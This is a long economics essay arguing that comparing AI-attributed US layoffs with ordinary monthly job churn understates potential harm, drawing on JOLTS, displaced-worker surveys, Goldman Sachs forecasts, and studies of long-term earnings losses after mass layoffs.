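# Why comparing AI job displacement to normal job churn may mislead

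## The comparison between AI job losses and ordinary job turnover

Job churn is the continuous movement of workers out of and into jobs, most of which leaves total employment unchanged. In the United States, about five million people leave an employer in a typical month, and about five million start with a new one. In the past few years, American companies have also announced layoffs that they attribute to artificial intelligence (AI). Economists and journalists have compared the jobs that AI has reportedly removed with the jobs that end every month anyway, and in that comparison the AI losses look tiny.

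The arithmetic is correct. The dispute is over the inference usually drawn from it, that AI job losses can do little lasting harm to workers, places or politics. Whether that follows depends on what kinds of job loss make up churn and whether AI causes the same kinds.

### How the comparison runs

The forecasting firm Oxford Economics made a clear version of this comparison in *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy*, a briefing published on January 7, 2026. According to Lichtenberg's *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (2026), the firm compared the nearly 55,000 US job cuts that employers had blamed on AI in the first eleven months of 2025 with the 1.5 to 1.8 million American workers who lose their jobs in any given month. The 55,000 figure came from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that tracks announced layoffs and the reasons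 employers give for them.

The comparison sets eleven months of AI job cuts against one month of overall job loss, which makes the AI share look larger than it is. The AI cuts averaged 5,000 a month, or about 0.3 percent of monthly job loss.

Besides the ratio, Oxford Economics noted that employers had blamed "market and economic conditions" for about four times as many cuts as AI. It also argued that productivity growth should be accelerating if AI were already replacing labor at scale, and generally it was not. The firm suspected that some companies were presenting ordinary layoffs as AI layoffs to please investors, in which case even 55,000 is too high. It cautioned that the productivity trend could change quickly if AI kept improving and many kinds of firms adopted it fast.

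The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here*, from September 2026, reports about 16,000 AI-related cuts a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million workers shed overall. That share, a little under 1 percent, is about triple the earlier one but still very small.

American Action Forum's *The Robots Are Coming* takes the comparison furthest, with a scenario in which every US employer eliminates a tenth of its jobs, or 16.4 million in total. Because 5 million Americans quit, lost or otherwise left a job in November 2025 alone, the paper equates that total to "just a bit over 3 months of business-as-usual job destruction".

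### The reassuring argument at full strength

Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Job loss is constant. More than a million Americans lose a job every month, in good years as well as bad ones.
2. Most people who lose a job find another.
3. AI adds little to the flow.
4. An economy that absorbs the ordinary flow every month can therefore absorb the AI losses too.

There is decent evidence for this. *An AI job apocalypse* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, reports that quarterly job losses as a share of employment have been falling for decades, except during the pandemic. AI is entering a calmer labor market than the internet did. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) looked back nearly 150 years and found that 1990 to 2017 was the most stable period in the history of the US labor market. Most people who lose their jobs also find work again. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics'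 *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), about two-thirds of those who lost jobs to closures, slack work or abolished positions between 2023 and 2025 had jobs in January 2026.

The stronger argument for the comparison is that the economy as a whole usually produces more when workers leave shrinking firms for growing ones. Deming and colleagues note that agriculture employed 40 percent of Americans at the start of the twentieth century and employs less than 2 percent today. A country that had protected every farm job would be much poorer. ITIF explains that automation raises productivity, which raises incomes, and people spend the extra income on things that other people have to make or do.

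In 2019, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo gave a more careful account that separates three effects of automation on the demand for labor. Machines take over tasks that people did (the displacement effect). Cheaper production raises demand for workers in the tasks that remain (the productivity effect). New technology also creates tasks in which people have the advantage (the reinstatement effect), as when power looms needed technicians. A layoff count measures only the displacement effect. The Economist tried to account for the other effects and estimated that AI had created around one million American jobs, against roughly 200,000 layoffs attributed to it since mid-2023. The share of prime-age Americans in work is still close to its record high.

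To be consistent, anyone who regards 16,000 AI layoffs a month as a national emergency should explain why the other 1.68 million job losses are not. If the harm lies in losing a job, a worker whose employer went bankrupt is harmed just as much as one laid off because of AI. About a hundred workers lose their jobs for other reasons for every one laid off because of AI.

### Gross flows, net change and displacement

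Gross flows are all hires and all separations in a period, and net change is hires minus separations. A separation is any end of a job, including a quit, a layoff or discharge, or another exit such as retirement. Displacement is a narrower category that covers only jobs lost because a workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished the position.

Suppose an insurance company's gross flows in a year are 100 hires and 100 separations, so its net change in employment is zero. Perhaps 85 people quit for better offers, ten retired, and the company fired five for cause, then filled every post with someone new who does the same work. In that case, nobody has been displaced. The company might instead have handed claims processing to an AI system, abolished 100 positions, dismissed people who had held them for a decade, and hired 100 engineers and salespeople in another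 city. The figures would be the same, but 100 people would have lost a job and perhaps a line of work.

Official statistics help by separating quits from layoffs. But the layoff figure, as BLS's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note* defines it, also includes seasonal workers whose season has ended and people fired for cause. Claims processors dismissed because of AI would be counted in the same total.

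The company could also shrink without dismissing anyone. If 100 people quit or retire, AI takes over part of their work, and the company hires only 40 replacements, it has 60 fewer workers and no layoffs. Economists can call job loss that happens because firms stop filling posts the hiring channel. Counts of announced cuts miss it, and it may be large. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported an estimate that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than pre-pandemic trends implied, with the missing workers "not being hired in the first place". The researchers who made the estimate caution that higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring may also have contributed to the gap.

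The calculation about three months of business as usual fails because it does not distinguish gross from net changes in employment. Sixteen million separations in an ordinary quarter leave unemployment roughly unchanged because employers refill most of the positions and many of the people leaving already have their next job, whereas abolishing sixteen million positions leaves no vacancies to fill. The American Action Forum does note that hires normally match separations, and it expects AI to create new jobs. That may well happen, but the argument then depends on that expectation, and the size of ordinary turnover adds very little to it.

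Net change in employment is a better yardstick for abolished jobs than total turnover, and it is far smaller. FRED Blog's *Total employment changes by thousands, while millions change jobs every month* reports 5,294,000 hires and 5,105,000 separations in January 2026, a net gain of 189,000. Losing another 189,000 positions would have raised separations by less than 4 percent but erased the month's net gain.

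AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2023), the source of the usual measure, counts a task as exposed if a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could cut the time it takes by at least half without loss of quality. Exposure is not a forecast of job loss. Nobody yet knows what share of exposed tasks puts a job at risk, and an exposed occupation may hardly use AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* cites several clerical occupations with high exposure and low current use. Headlines that treat exposed workers as certain to lose their jobs overstate the threat about as badly as the comparison with normal churn can understate it.

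### Why the average job loss is a poor guide to harm

Job churn counts a waiter who changes restaurants and a 55-year-old machinist whose plant has closed in the same total. Dividing AI layoffs by that total treats each layoff as an average job loss. But the harm from losing a job varies greatly with who loses it, where, how fast others are losing theirs, and whether comparable work remains.

Fortune (2026) reported a Goldman Sachs analysis of workers displaced by technology. Over the following decade, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much in cumulative earnings as the rest. They changed occupations more readily and moved into more analytical work. These findings are more reassuring if AI mainly displaces young graduates than if it mainly displaces older office staff without degrees.

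Place matters because a local economy has to absorb local job losses. Optimists about AI accept this too. *AI versus the China Shock*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, argues that the jobs lost to Chinese imports would have been a small fraction of normal churn if they had been spread evenly across the country. But the losses were concentrated, and some manufacturing towns never recovered. The group expects AI to do less damage because the exposed workers are better educated and more widely scattered. Its optimism therefore depends on who the exposed workers are and where they live, rather than on a national ratio of losses to churn, which would have been misleading about the China shock.

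The speed of displacement matters because retraining and job creation have limits. *Too Fast to Adjust* (2026), from the Inter-American Development Bank, models displaced routine workers entering a retraining pipeline with limited capacity. In the model, faster adoption causes the same displacement over a shorter period. Federal Reserve Governor Barr (2026) warned in a speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, that AI adoption may be much faster than that of earlier general-purpose technologies and so may leave workers and businesses less time to adapt.

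The biggest potential difference between AI job losses and ordinary layoffs is probably whether comparable work remains. A bookkeeper whose employer fails can take the same skills to another firm. But if software does the bookkeeping, other firms are buying that software too, and the skills lose value everywhere at about the same time. Industrial robots seem to have had a milder effect of this sort. *Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) found that workers' chances of moving into better-paid occupations have fallen sharply since 2000, partly because of robot adoption. Optimists answer that jobs are more than bundles of tasks, and that people whose tasks AI takes over mostly find new things to do in the same role. So far that has often been true.

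This objection does not make current AI layoffs a large national problem. If AI caused 1 percent of job losses and each did three times the average harm, AI would still account for only about 3 percent of the total harm from job loss. The objection matters when the losses grow, when they are concentrated in particular occupations or places, or when they occur because employers hire fewer people, since the count misses those losses.

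### How many so far, how many to come, and at what cost

Arguments about the comparison often slide between three questions that need different evidence.

AI has probably removed few jobs so far, relative to a workforce of about 160 million. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from Stanford's economic policy institute, judges the effect on overall employment likely small, though it allows for pockets of disruption that aggregate data would not show. Challenger's count of job cuts attributed to AI averages about 16,000 a month this year, and Goldman Sachs' *The jobs AI is likely to boost and those it may disrupt* estimates that AI reduced monthly payroll growth by roughly 16,000 jobs over a year. The two figures measure different things, and their match is a coincidence. Challenger counts announced layoffs and relies on employers' stated reasons, as Human Resources Director's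 *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out. Goldman estimates a net effect, subtracting the jobs AI supports from the jobs it replaces. The Economist made its own net calculation and estimated a gain in jobs.

The number of jobs lost to AI so far is weak evidence of how many it will eventually remove, because both the technology and its use are changing quickly. Barr described three possible scenarios, including gradual adoption, a "jobless boom" with soaring layoffs, and a stall. He thought the evidence so far best fit gradual adoption but did not rule out the others. His colleague Cook (2026), in *Opening Remarks for the "AI and Productivity across the Economy" Panel*, raised the possibility that jobs disappear before new ones arrive, so that unemployment rises for a time even if there are eventually enough jobs.

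Comparing AI job losses with ordinary turnover puts the number of jobs lost so far in context, but it doesn't measure the harm to each worker, which can be severe even when total losses are low. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labor economist Berger (2026) is reasonably confident both that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment and that it will cause significant gross disruption. He expects this disruption to be often "very unpleasant", with falling wages and costly transitions for the workers involved, even if net employment barely moves.

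### What would count as lasting harm and as political instability

Lasting harm here means scarring, a loss of earnings or employment that persists for years after a worker has found a new job. A few months out of work followed by a similar job at similar pay is a real hardship, but it doesn't qualify. A reasonable threshold is a clear gap in earnings or employment, five or more years after the job loss, between people who lost jobs and otherwise similar people who kept theirs. Leaving the workforce for good well before retirement age also counts. Lasting harm can also reach people who never held the lost jobs because, as Barr notes, entering a weak labor market can hold down earnings persistently. For places, the equivalent is a local employment rate that stays below that of comparable areas for about a decade.

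Political instability is a durable shift of support toward parties or leaders who reject existing institutions, or unrest serious enough to disrupt government. Voters punishing incumbents for a bad economy doesn't qualify, because a system that lets them do so is working. Job loss can plausibly contribute to a durable shift in support. Petrova and colleagues find that workers whose expected lifetime earnings decline are more likely to support populists, so automation could affect politics without causing unemployment. It may not even need to cause actual losses. Research described by Noahpinion found widespread fear of being replaced by AI, especially among the workers most exposed to it, but no link between exposure and losing a job.

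## What labor turnover statistics count

The size of ordinary job churn depends on what is counted. American employers recorded about 59 million quits and layoffs in 2025. But in an average year from 2023 to 2025, about 2.5 million Americans were displaced, a count that excludes quits and firings for cause. Of those, 1.1 million had held the lost job for at least three years. The same forecast of AI job losses can look trivial beside 59 million and alarming beside 1.1 million.

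### Four ways of counting the end of a job

The largest totals come from the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS). Each month, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a random sample of about 21,000 businesses and government offices how many people joined and left their payrolls. It sorts the departures into quits, layoffs and discharges, and other separations. It then scales the results to match employment in its much larger payroll survey.

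JOLTS counts hires and separations, and one person can account for several in a year. If a factory suspends a machinist without pay for two weeks, BLS records a layoff, because the suspension lasts more than seven days, and a hire when the machinist returns. A student who takes a summer job and a Christmas job adds two hires and two separations, while a bookkeeper dismissed after twelve years adds one separation. Seasonal adjustment smooths the monthly pattern of short jobs but leaves them in the annual total.

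In October 2026, the latest month available, employers made 5.4 million hires and recorded 5.2 million separations (Newsroom America, *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October*, 2026). Hires were 3.4 percent of employment, quits 2.1 percent and layoffs 1 percent (Irwin, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, 2026). January was similar, with separations that included 3.1 million quits and 1.6 million layoffs (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Job Openings and Labor Turnover*, 2026).

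Business Employment Dynamics, also from BLS, counts jobs instead of people. It uses the records employers file for state unemployment insurance to compare each private workplace's headcount at the end of one quarter with its headcount at the end of the next. Gross job gains are the total increases at new and growing workplaces, and gross job losses are the total decreases at shrinking and closing ones. In the first quarter of 2026, gains were 7.4 million and losses were 7.3 million (Newsroom America, *Gross Job Gains Hit 7.4 Million in First Quarter 2026, BLS Reports*, 2026).

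In the same three months, JOLTS recorded 14.6 million quits and layoffs, about twice as many. Some of the gap exists because JOLTS also covers government, but most of it exists because employers usually replace people who leave, which keeps headcount the same.

This makes Business Employment Dynamics better for detecting the hiring channel. For the insurance company that replaced only 40 of the 100 people who left, JOLTS would show no layoffs, but Business Employment Dynamics would show 60 lost jobs. But if the company replaced 100 claims processors with 100 salespeople in the same building during the same quarter, Business Employment Dynamics would show no change.

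Unemployment claims are the fastest source. State agencies count new applications for benefits every week, and the US Department of Labor publishes the national total within days. In recent calm years the total has been a little over 200,000 a week, or about 11 to 12 million a year, roughly half the number of layoffs in JOLTS. People generally qualify only if they lost a job through no fault of their own and had earned enough beforehand. That excludes most people who quit, people fired for misconduct, new graduates and the self-employed. Many people who qualify never apply. A second weekly series counts people still receiving benefits. It falls when they find work, but also when their benefits run out, in most states after about six months.

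The Displaced Worker Supplement comes closest to measuring the job losses that people worry about with AI. *Worker Displacement* (2026), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), describes it as a set of questions added every second January since 1984 to the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. Interviewers ask everyone aged 20 or over whether they lost or left a job in the previous three calendar years for one of the reasons that define displacement, or a similar one. Those who say yes choose a specific reason. BLS leaves out anyone who names the end of a seasonal job, the failure of their own business or "some other reason", and classifies the rest as displaced.

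The survey does not list technology as a reason for losing a job. A claims processor whose work went to an AI system would probably choose "position or shift abolished", but so would a manager who became redundant in a merger. The survey therefore cannot measure how many people AI has displaced. It also excludes the self-employed. A freelance illustrator who loses clients to image generators would normally appear in none of the four sources.

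### Workers displaced between 2023 and 2025

BLS published the latest displacement results in August 2026. From 2023 to 2025, 7.4 million people were displaced, 1.2 million more than in the previous survey, which covered 2021 to 2023. Of the 7.4 million, 3.3 million were long-tenured, meaning they had held the lost job for at least three years, and that group grew by 746,000.

By January 2026, 66.1 percent of the long-tenured group had jobs again, almost the same share as two years earlier. 18.3 percent were unemployed, and 15.7 percent were neither working nor looking for work.

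The bigger change was in pay. Among long-tenured workers who had lost full-time jobs, were back in full-time work and reported their old earnings, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, compared with 62 percent in January 2024. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Long-tenured displaced workers who lost full-time wage and salary jobs*, about 27 percent of all the workers in this group earned at least a fifth less than before, and about 23 percent earned at least a fifth more.

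The 49 percent figure leaves out the people who fared worst. Of the 1.94 million long-tenured workers who had lost full-time jobs and were working again, one in ten had only part-time work and others were self-employed. If those who did not report their old earnings resemble those who did, about 40 percent of the 1.94 million were back in full-time employment at equal or better pay. Including people with no job lowers the share to a little over a quarter, assuming that people who lost full-time jobs found work about as often as the whole long-tenured group.

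These numbers warrant caution. Some of the workers had lost their jobs in early 2023 and had three years to recover, while others had been out of work for only a few weeks. The previous survey also covered an exceptional hiring boom, so part of the fall from 62 to 49 percent may be a return to normal. The earnings figures probably rest on several hundred interviews, so a two-point change would mean little, but a 13-point drop is hard to explain by chance.

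Displaced white-collar workers had no visible advantage in finding new work. BLS found reemployment rates between 65 and 69 percent in all the major occupational groups. Workers displaced from professional and technical services, which include law, accounting and consulting, did somewhat worse than average, with 59 percent reemployed and 31 percent unemployed. In the information sector, 77 percent had found work, but the samples for both industries are small.

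BLS also found no statistically significant difference in reemployment between long-tenured displaced workers who had received written notice that their job would end and those who had not, whatever the reason for the job loss. About 45 percent had received notice. This bears on the argument, sometimes made by optimists about AI, that workers can see it coming, though a few weeks' or months' notice is much less than several years of watching a technology improve.

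### One forecast against five totals

The investment bank Goldman Sachs has forecast how many workers AI will displace, so the comparison can be made with numbers. In Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025), the economists Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong examined more than 800 occupations and assumed that generative AI would raise labor productivity by about 15 percent once firms had fully adopted it. Their baseline was that AI would displace 6 to 7 percent of US workers, with a range of 3 to 14 percent under other assumptions. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (March 2026) repeated the baseline and estimated that the transition would take about ten years. The baseline amounts to about 11 million people, or 1.1 million a year.

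The bank has since raised the forecast. In Goldman Sachs' *How will AI impact the labor market*, a podcast from June 2026, Briggs said that AI would displace about 9 percent of workers, or 15 million people, over ten years, an average of 1.5 million a year. The productivity assumption is still 15 percent, so the increase does not come from a higher estimate of what AI can do. According to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026), the earlier method measured the stock of unemployed workers, and the newer one measures the flow of workers out of jobs. Someone who loses a job in March and starts another in May adds one to the year's flow but is part of the stock for only two months.

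The new method assumes that each 1 percent gain in productivity from technology raises the job destruction rate by 0.5 to 0.6 percent over the following two years. At the top of that range, a 15 percent productivity gain would raise the rate by 9 percent. The newer forecast is also better to compare with turnover statistics because both measure flows.

The table divides each forecast by five annual totals. The quits and layoffs figures are sums of the monthly data for 2025 in *JOLTS analysis* (2026) from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank. The figure for lost jobs is the 29 million a year that Briggs cites, which is close to four times the latest quarterly figure from Business Employment Dynamics. The displacement figures are the three-year totals for 2023 to 2025 divided by three.

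| Annual total | Size | Older forecast (1.1 million a year) | Newer forecast (1.5 million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quits and layoffs | 59.2 million | 2% | 3% |
| Jobs lost at shrinking and closing workplaces | 29 million | 4% | 5% |
| Layoffs and discharges | 21.2 million | 5% | 7% |
| All displaced workers | 2.5 million | 45% | 61% |
| Long-tenured displaced workers | 1.1 million | 99% | 135% |

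So a forecast that equals 5 percent of layoffs is also as large as the total number of long-tenured workers displaced each year. I would put the most weight on the fourth row because it measures displacement, which is what Goldman is forecasting.

The last row would be the right comparison only if everyone displaced by AI had held their job for at least three years, but some will have held theirs for less. About 45 percent of the workers displaced from 2023 to 2025 were long-tenured. If AI displaced the same mix of people, the older forecast would raise displacement by about 45 percent among both short-tenured and long-tenured workers. Long-tenured workers could well make up a smaller share of those displaced by AI, because Goldman expects entry-level workers in their 20s and 30s to be the most affected.

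The forecast is also uncertain. Goldman's original range implies that AI would increase annual displacement by anywhere from about 20 percent to nearly 100 percent.

### Why the totals do not line up

From 2023 to 2025, JOLTS recorded 61 million layoffs and discharges, about eight for every person the displacement survey counted. Much of that gap comes from what each source includes. The displacement survey excludes firings for cause and seasonal jobs that ended, and many people called back to work after two weeks would not say they had lost a job. JOLTS also counts someone laid off three times as three layoffs, while the survey counts that person once.

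Recall error probably explains some of the gap. Interviewers ask about events up to three years in the past, and people forget jobs that were short or ended badly. True displacement is therefore probably higher than 2.5 million a year, which would make the table's 45 percent too high. The bias should be smaller for long-tenured workers, since few people forget losing a job they had held for a decade.

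Goldman's "displaced" workers do not match the survey's definition exactly either. Briggs also described them as workers who would be "reallocated to new positions". Any who move to another role with the same employer, or retire without being replaced, would not appear in the displacement survey. Others might have lost their jobs even without AI, for example because their employer was failing, so they would not increase the existing total.

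Trends within a single source avoid most of these problems. Between the 2021–23 and 2023–25 periods, which overlap by a year, layoffs in JOLTS rose by about 12 percent, while displacement of long-tenured workers rose by about 29 percent. These figures don't show whether AI was a cause, but they show that the costlier kind of job loss can grow much faster than the total.

### Whether displaced workers can find jobs

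Dividing a ten-year forecast by ten assumes the losses arrive evenly, but Goldman's own research suggests they may not. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an October note in which Briggs found that firms have automated routine jobs mostly during recessions. Across 25 occupations disrupted by earlier technologies, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. Briggs also expects slower hiring to reduce employment by 3 percent, on top of the 9 percent displaced.

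If half of the 15 million displacements happened in two bad years, that would be 3.75 million a year, or 18 percent of current layoffs. Layoffs rose by about that much in the last deep recession before the pandemic, from 23.5 million in 2007 to 27.5 million in 2009, according to EPI's figures. The extra 4 million equaled only 7 percent of normal churn, measured as all quits and layoffs in 2007, yet unemployment roughly doubled, reaching 10 percent in October 2009.

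Total churn fell during that recession because workers who feared for their prospects quit less often. Quits dropped by 40 percent between 2007 and 2009, and hires fell from 63.8 million to 46.8 million. Hiring fell by more than four times as much as layoffs rose. High turnover is reassuring when it means that people who lose jobs can find new ones, and the hiring rate measures that more directly than the number of separations does.

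By that measure, 2025 and 2026 have been bad years to lose a job. The monthly hires rate was between 3.2 and 3.4 percent throughout 2025 and dipped to 3.1 percent in February 2026, compared with 3.8 or 3.9 percent in most months of 2019. The recent rates resemble those of 2011 to 2013, when unemployment was far higher. Unemployment has stayed low this time because employers have also laid off few people. Low layoffs help workers who already have jobs, but they do less for people who have just lost one or are looking for their first. Elise Gould, an economist at EPI, wrote of the September data that "new entrants still have a hard time breaking in".

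When fewer workers quit, job seekers have fewer openings, since a worker who quits usually leaves a vacancy. The quits rate was 2.1 percent in October 2026, compared with about 2.3 percent in 2019 and 3 percent at its peak in the hiring boom.

*US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (ABC News, 2026) reports that employers added an average of 86,000 jobs a month in 2026, up from 9,700 in 2025, and attributes the earlier stall to high interest rates and uncertainty about tariffs. Irwin reports that October's increase in job openings came largely from white-collar fields that seem vulnerable to AI, including 162,000 more openings in finance and insurance. This is evidence against the view that demand for such workers is already collapsing. However, an opening is only a job that an employer is trying to fill, and the hires rate did not change that month.

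Briggs reasonably argues that a small increase in job creation could absorb the workers AI displaces. The United States creates around 30 million jobs a year, so creating 5 percent more would add 1.5 million, enough for everyone displaced in the newer forecast. He expects AI to raise unemployment by less than one percentage point in any given year. The additional jobs would offset the losses if they appear at about the same time and displaced workers can do them. Briggs himself says the bigger question is whether job creation will speed up fast enough.

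### Churn as change in the mix of occupations

Economists also use "churn" to mean how quickly the mix of occupations changes. This kind of churn rises when, say, the share of workers who are typists falls and the share who are nurses grows. A million waiters could swap restaurants without affecting it.

The usual index compares each occupation's share of employment at two dates, adds up the absolute changes and divides by two, though some versions skip the division. The formula is ½ Σ |sᵢ(end) − sᵢ(start)|, where sᵢ is the share of workers in occupation i. If a town's workers are 30 percent clerks, 30 percent nurses and 40 percent drivers, and ten years later the shares are 25, 33 and 42 percent, the changes of 5, 3 and 2 points add up to 10. The index is therefore 5 percent, which is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the original mix.

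Deming, Ong and Summers used a measure of this kind to find that 1990 to 2017 was the most stable period since the late nineteenth century. They attribute the slowdown mainly to the size of earlier changes, including the movement of workers out of farming. They also saw signs that change had sped up again. Retail sales employment had fallen by about a quarter in a decade, and the share of workers in science, technology and engineering jobs had grown by more than half since 2010.

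An earlier ITIF study, *False Alarmism* (2017) by Robert Atkinson and John Wu, reached a similar conclusion from census data going back to 1850. Atkinson and Wu found that occupational churn in the two decades before 2015 was only 38 percent of its level from 1950 to 2000, and concluded that fears of unprecedented technological disruption were badly overstated. That seems right for those decades. But both studies mostly cover years before generative AI, so they show that the economy has coped with faster occupational change in the past, without showing how fast occupations will change next.

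In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, published *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*. It used the index to compare the 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with similar periods starting in 1984, as computers spread through offices, and in 1996, as the internet did. The occupational mix changed slightly faster after ChatGPT's release than in the earlier periods, by about one percentage point more than in the internet era. Some of that shift had begun before the release, and the Budget Lab found no discernible disruption across the labor market as a whole.

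This is better evidence than a layoff count because it would pick up occupations that shrink through reduced hiring. But 33 months is early in the life of a technology, and the data end in the summer of 2025. The index could also miss job losses from AI because it uses shares of employed people. If every occupation lost a tenth of its jobs, the index would stay at zero. It also cannot distinguish an occupation that shrinks as older workers retire from one that shrinks because employers dismiss mid-career workers, although the second is much more likely to cause lasting harm.

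## Earnings after mass layoffs

Workers who lose long-held jobs in mass layoffs earn less for many years than similar workers who keep theirs, even after finding new work. Many studies define a mass layoff as a lasting cut of 30 percent or more in one employer's workforce. For American men, the average loss over the following two decades equals between one and three years of pay, and it is largest for those who lose their jobs when unemployment is high. Most other job losses seem to reduce earnings much less, so the effect of AI layoffs on earnings may depend on which kind they resemble.

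### How an event study measures the loss

Comparing a worker's pay just before and after a layoff is the simplest way to measure its cost, but tends to understate it. Struggling employers often reduce pay before a layoff by cutting overtime or suspending workers, and the workers would probably have received raises if they had kept their jobs. An event study addresses both problems by tracking the pay gap between affected workers and comparable unaffected workers from well before the layoff until well after it.

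*Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) applied this method to records that Pennsylvania employers filed for unemployment insurance. The records covered the quarterly earnings of 5 percent of the state's workers from 1974 to 1986, along with the size of each employer. The study counted workers as displaced if they had been with one employer for at least six years by the start of 1980 and left between 1980 and 1986, at a time when that employer's workforce was at least 30 percent below its late-1970s peak. The records do not give reasons for leaving, but most people who leave a firm that has shrunk this much have probably lost their jobs. The comparison group met the same seniority requirement and stayed with one employer through 1986.

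Workers displaced in the last quarter of 1981 earned an average of $21,868 a year from 1974 to 1979 and $19,759 in 1986, in 1987 dollars, a fall of about $2,100. Over the same period, the comparison group's earnings rose by about $3,100, from $24,672 to $27,767. If the displaced workers' earnings would otherwise have risen by the same amount, losing their jobs was costing them about $5,200 a year by 1986. Comparing their 1986 pay with their 1981 pay, which had already fallen, would have shown a loss of only $499.

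The full analysis pools everyone displaced over the seven years in one regression:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + βxᵢₜ + Σₖ δₖDᵢₜᵏ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the earnings of worker i in quarter t. The term αᵢ captures permanent differences between workers, such as talent or education, and γₜ captures whatever raises or lowers everyone's pay in that quarter. xᵢₜ adjusts for age and sex, and εᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder. Each Dᵢₜᵏ equals 1 if worker i left the job exactly k quarters earlier and 0 otherwise, with negative k for quarters before the departure. For someone who left at the end of 1981, the variable for k = 20 equals 1 at the end of 1986, so δ₂₀ is the average effect of displacement on quarterly earnings five years later. Together, the δ values trace the loss from five years before the departure to more than six years after it.

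Jacobson and colleagues found that workers' earnings began to slip about three years before they left their jobs, and were about $1,000 per quarter below the expected level just before they left. Earnings then dropped sharply and recovered a little. In the fifth year after workers left, the loss was still about 25 percent of their earlier earnings, barely smaller than in the third year. Unemployment explained at most a quarter of the total loss, because the rest came after nearly everyone had found steady work.

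These workers lost their jobs at an exceptionally bad time and place. Three-quarters of them had worked in manufacturing, and western Pennsylvania had double-digit unemployment. The fifth-year earnings loss was about 34 percent for workers displaced in Pittsburgh in 1982, compared with 19 percent in Philadelphia in 1985. On the other hand, the researchers excluded the roughly one in four departing workers who never had earnings in Pennsylvania again, since some had moved away or become self-employed. Counting their earnings as zero would have added about 15 percentage points to the loss.

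An earlier version of the research, *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992), found that people who left employers that were not shrinking so fast saw their earnings fall by only about half as much and recover within three to five years. Many of them had probably quit. The same records that show lasting damage from mass layoffs therefore also provide some of the best evidence for treating ordinary churn as mostly harmless.

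### The cost in good times and bad

*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) provides national evidence over a longer period. It uses Social Security earnings records from 1974 to 2008 and focuses on men aged 50 or younger who had worked for the same employer for at least three years. It counts a mass layoff when an employer with at least 50 workers shrinks by 30 to 99 percent over two years. To exclude temporary swings, it also requires that the employer had not just grown by more than 30 percent and was still more than 10 percent below its starting size a year after the cut.

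An employer that goes from 1,000 workers to 650 and stays there meets this definition, but an insurer with 5,000 workers that dismisses 300 claims processors because of AI does not. Many of the layoffs that companies attribute to AI are probably like the insurer's, so applying these estimates to them takes some caution. However, Davis and von Wachter note that survey studies that don't restrict firm size or layoff size have found similar losses.

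In the first year, men displaced during economic expansions earned 25 percent less than they otherwise would have, and those displaced in recessions earned 39 percent less. Ten to twenty years later, the losses were still about 10 percent for men displaced in expansions and 15 to 20 percent for those displaced in recessions.

To express the entire loss as one number, Davis and von Wachter calculated its present value, which gives less weight to money lost further in the future. They used 20 years and a discount rate of 5 percent:

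Present value = Σₛ Lₛ / 1.05ˢ⁻¹, for s = 1 to 20

Lₛ is the loss in year s, counting the year of displacement as year 1. For years 11 to 20 they assumed that losses fade at a common rate, because they could not observe workers displaced late in the period for that long.

A man who earns $60,000 and loses his job in an expansion might lose 25 percent of his previous pay ($15,000) in the first year, 15 percent ($9,000) in each of the next four and 10 percent ($6,000) in each of the following fifteen. These losses roughly follow the average pattern and total $141,000. Discounting reduces the $6,000 lost in year 20 to about $2,400, and the present value of all the losses is about $98,000, or 1.6 years of his old pay. If he loses the job in a recession instead, and the losses are 39, 22 and 15 percent over the same periods, the present value is about $147,000, or 2.5 years of his old pay.

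In the first case, only about a third of the earnings loss occurs in the first three years. The government's displacement survey covers only the previous three years, so a worker it counts as successfully reemployed may still have most of the loss ahead.

Across all years, the loss averaged 1.7 years of earnings. It was 1.4 years when unemployment was below 6 percent and 2.8 years when unemployment was above 8 percent. The table gives Davis and von Wachter's finer breakdown.

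| Unemployment rate in the year of displacement | Present value of loss, in years of previous earnings | Loss as a share of expected earnings over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.1 | 10% |
| 5 to 5.9% | 1.6 | 11% |
| 6 to 6.9% | 1.6 | 11% |
| 7 to 7.9% | 2.1 | 14% |
| 8% or more | 2.8 | 20% |

Women lost 1.5 years of earnings on average, slightly less than men. All these figures are averages, and individual losses vary widely around them.

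Today's low unemployment suggests the smaller losses toward the top of the table. But hiring is slow, and in most of the years that Davis and von Wachter studied, low unemployment and brisk hiring went together. Their results do not show which one limited workers' losses. If it was mainly hiring, people losing long-held jobs now could fare worse than the unemployment rate implies. Other factors mattered too, since the unemployment rate accounted for only about a quarter of the year-to-year variation in losses.

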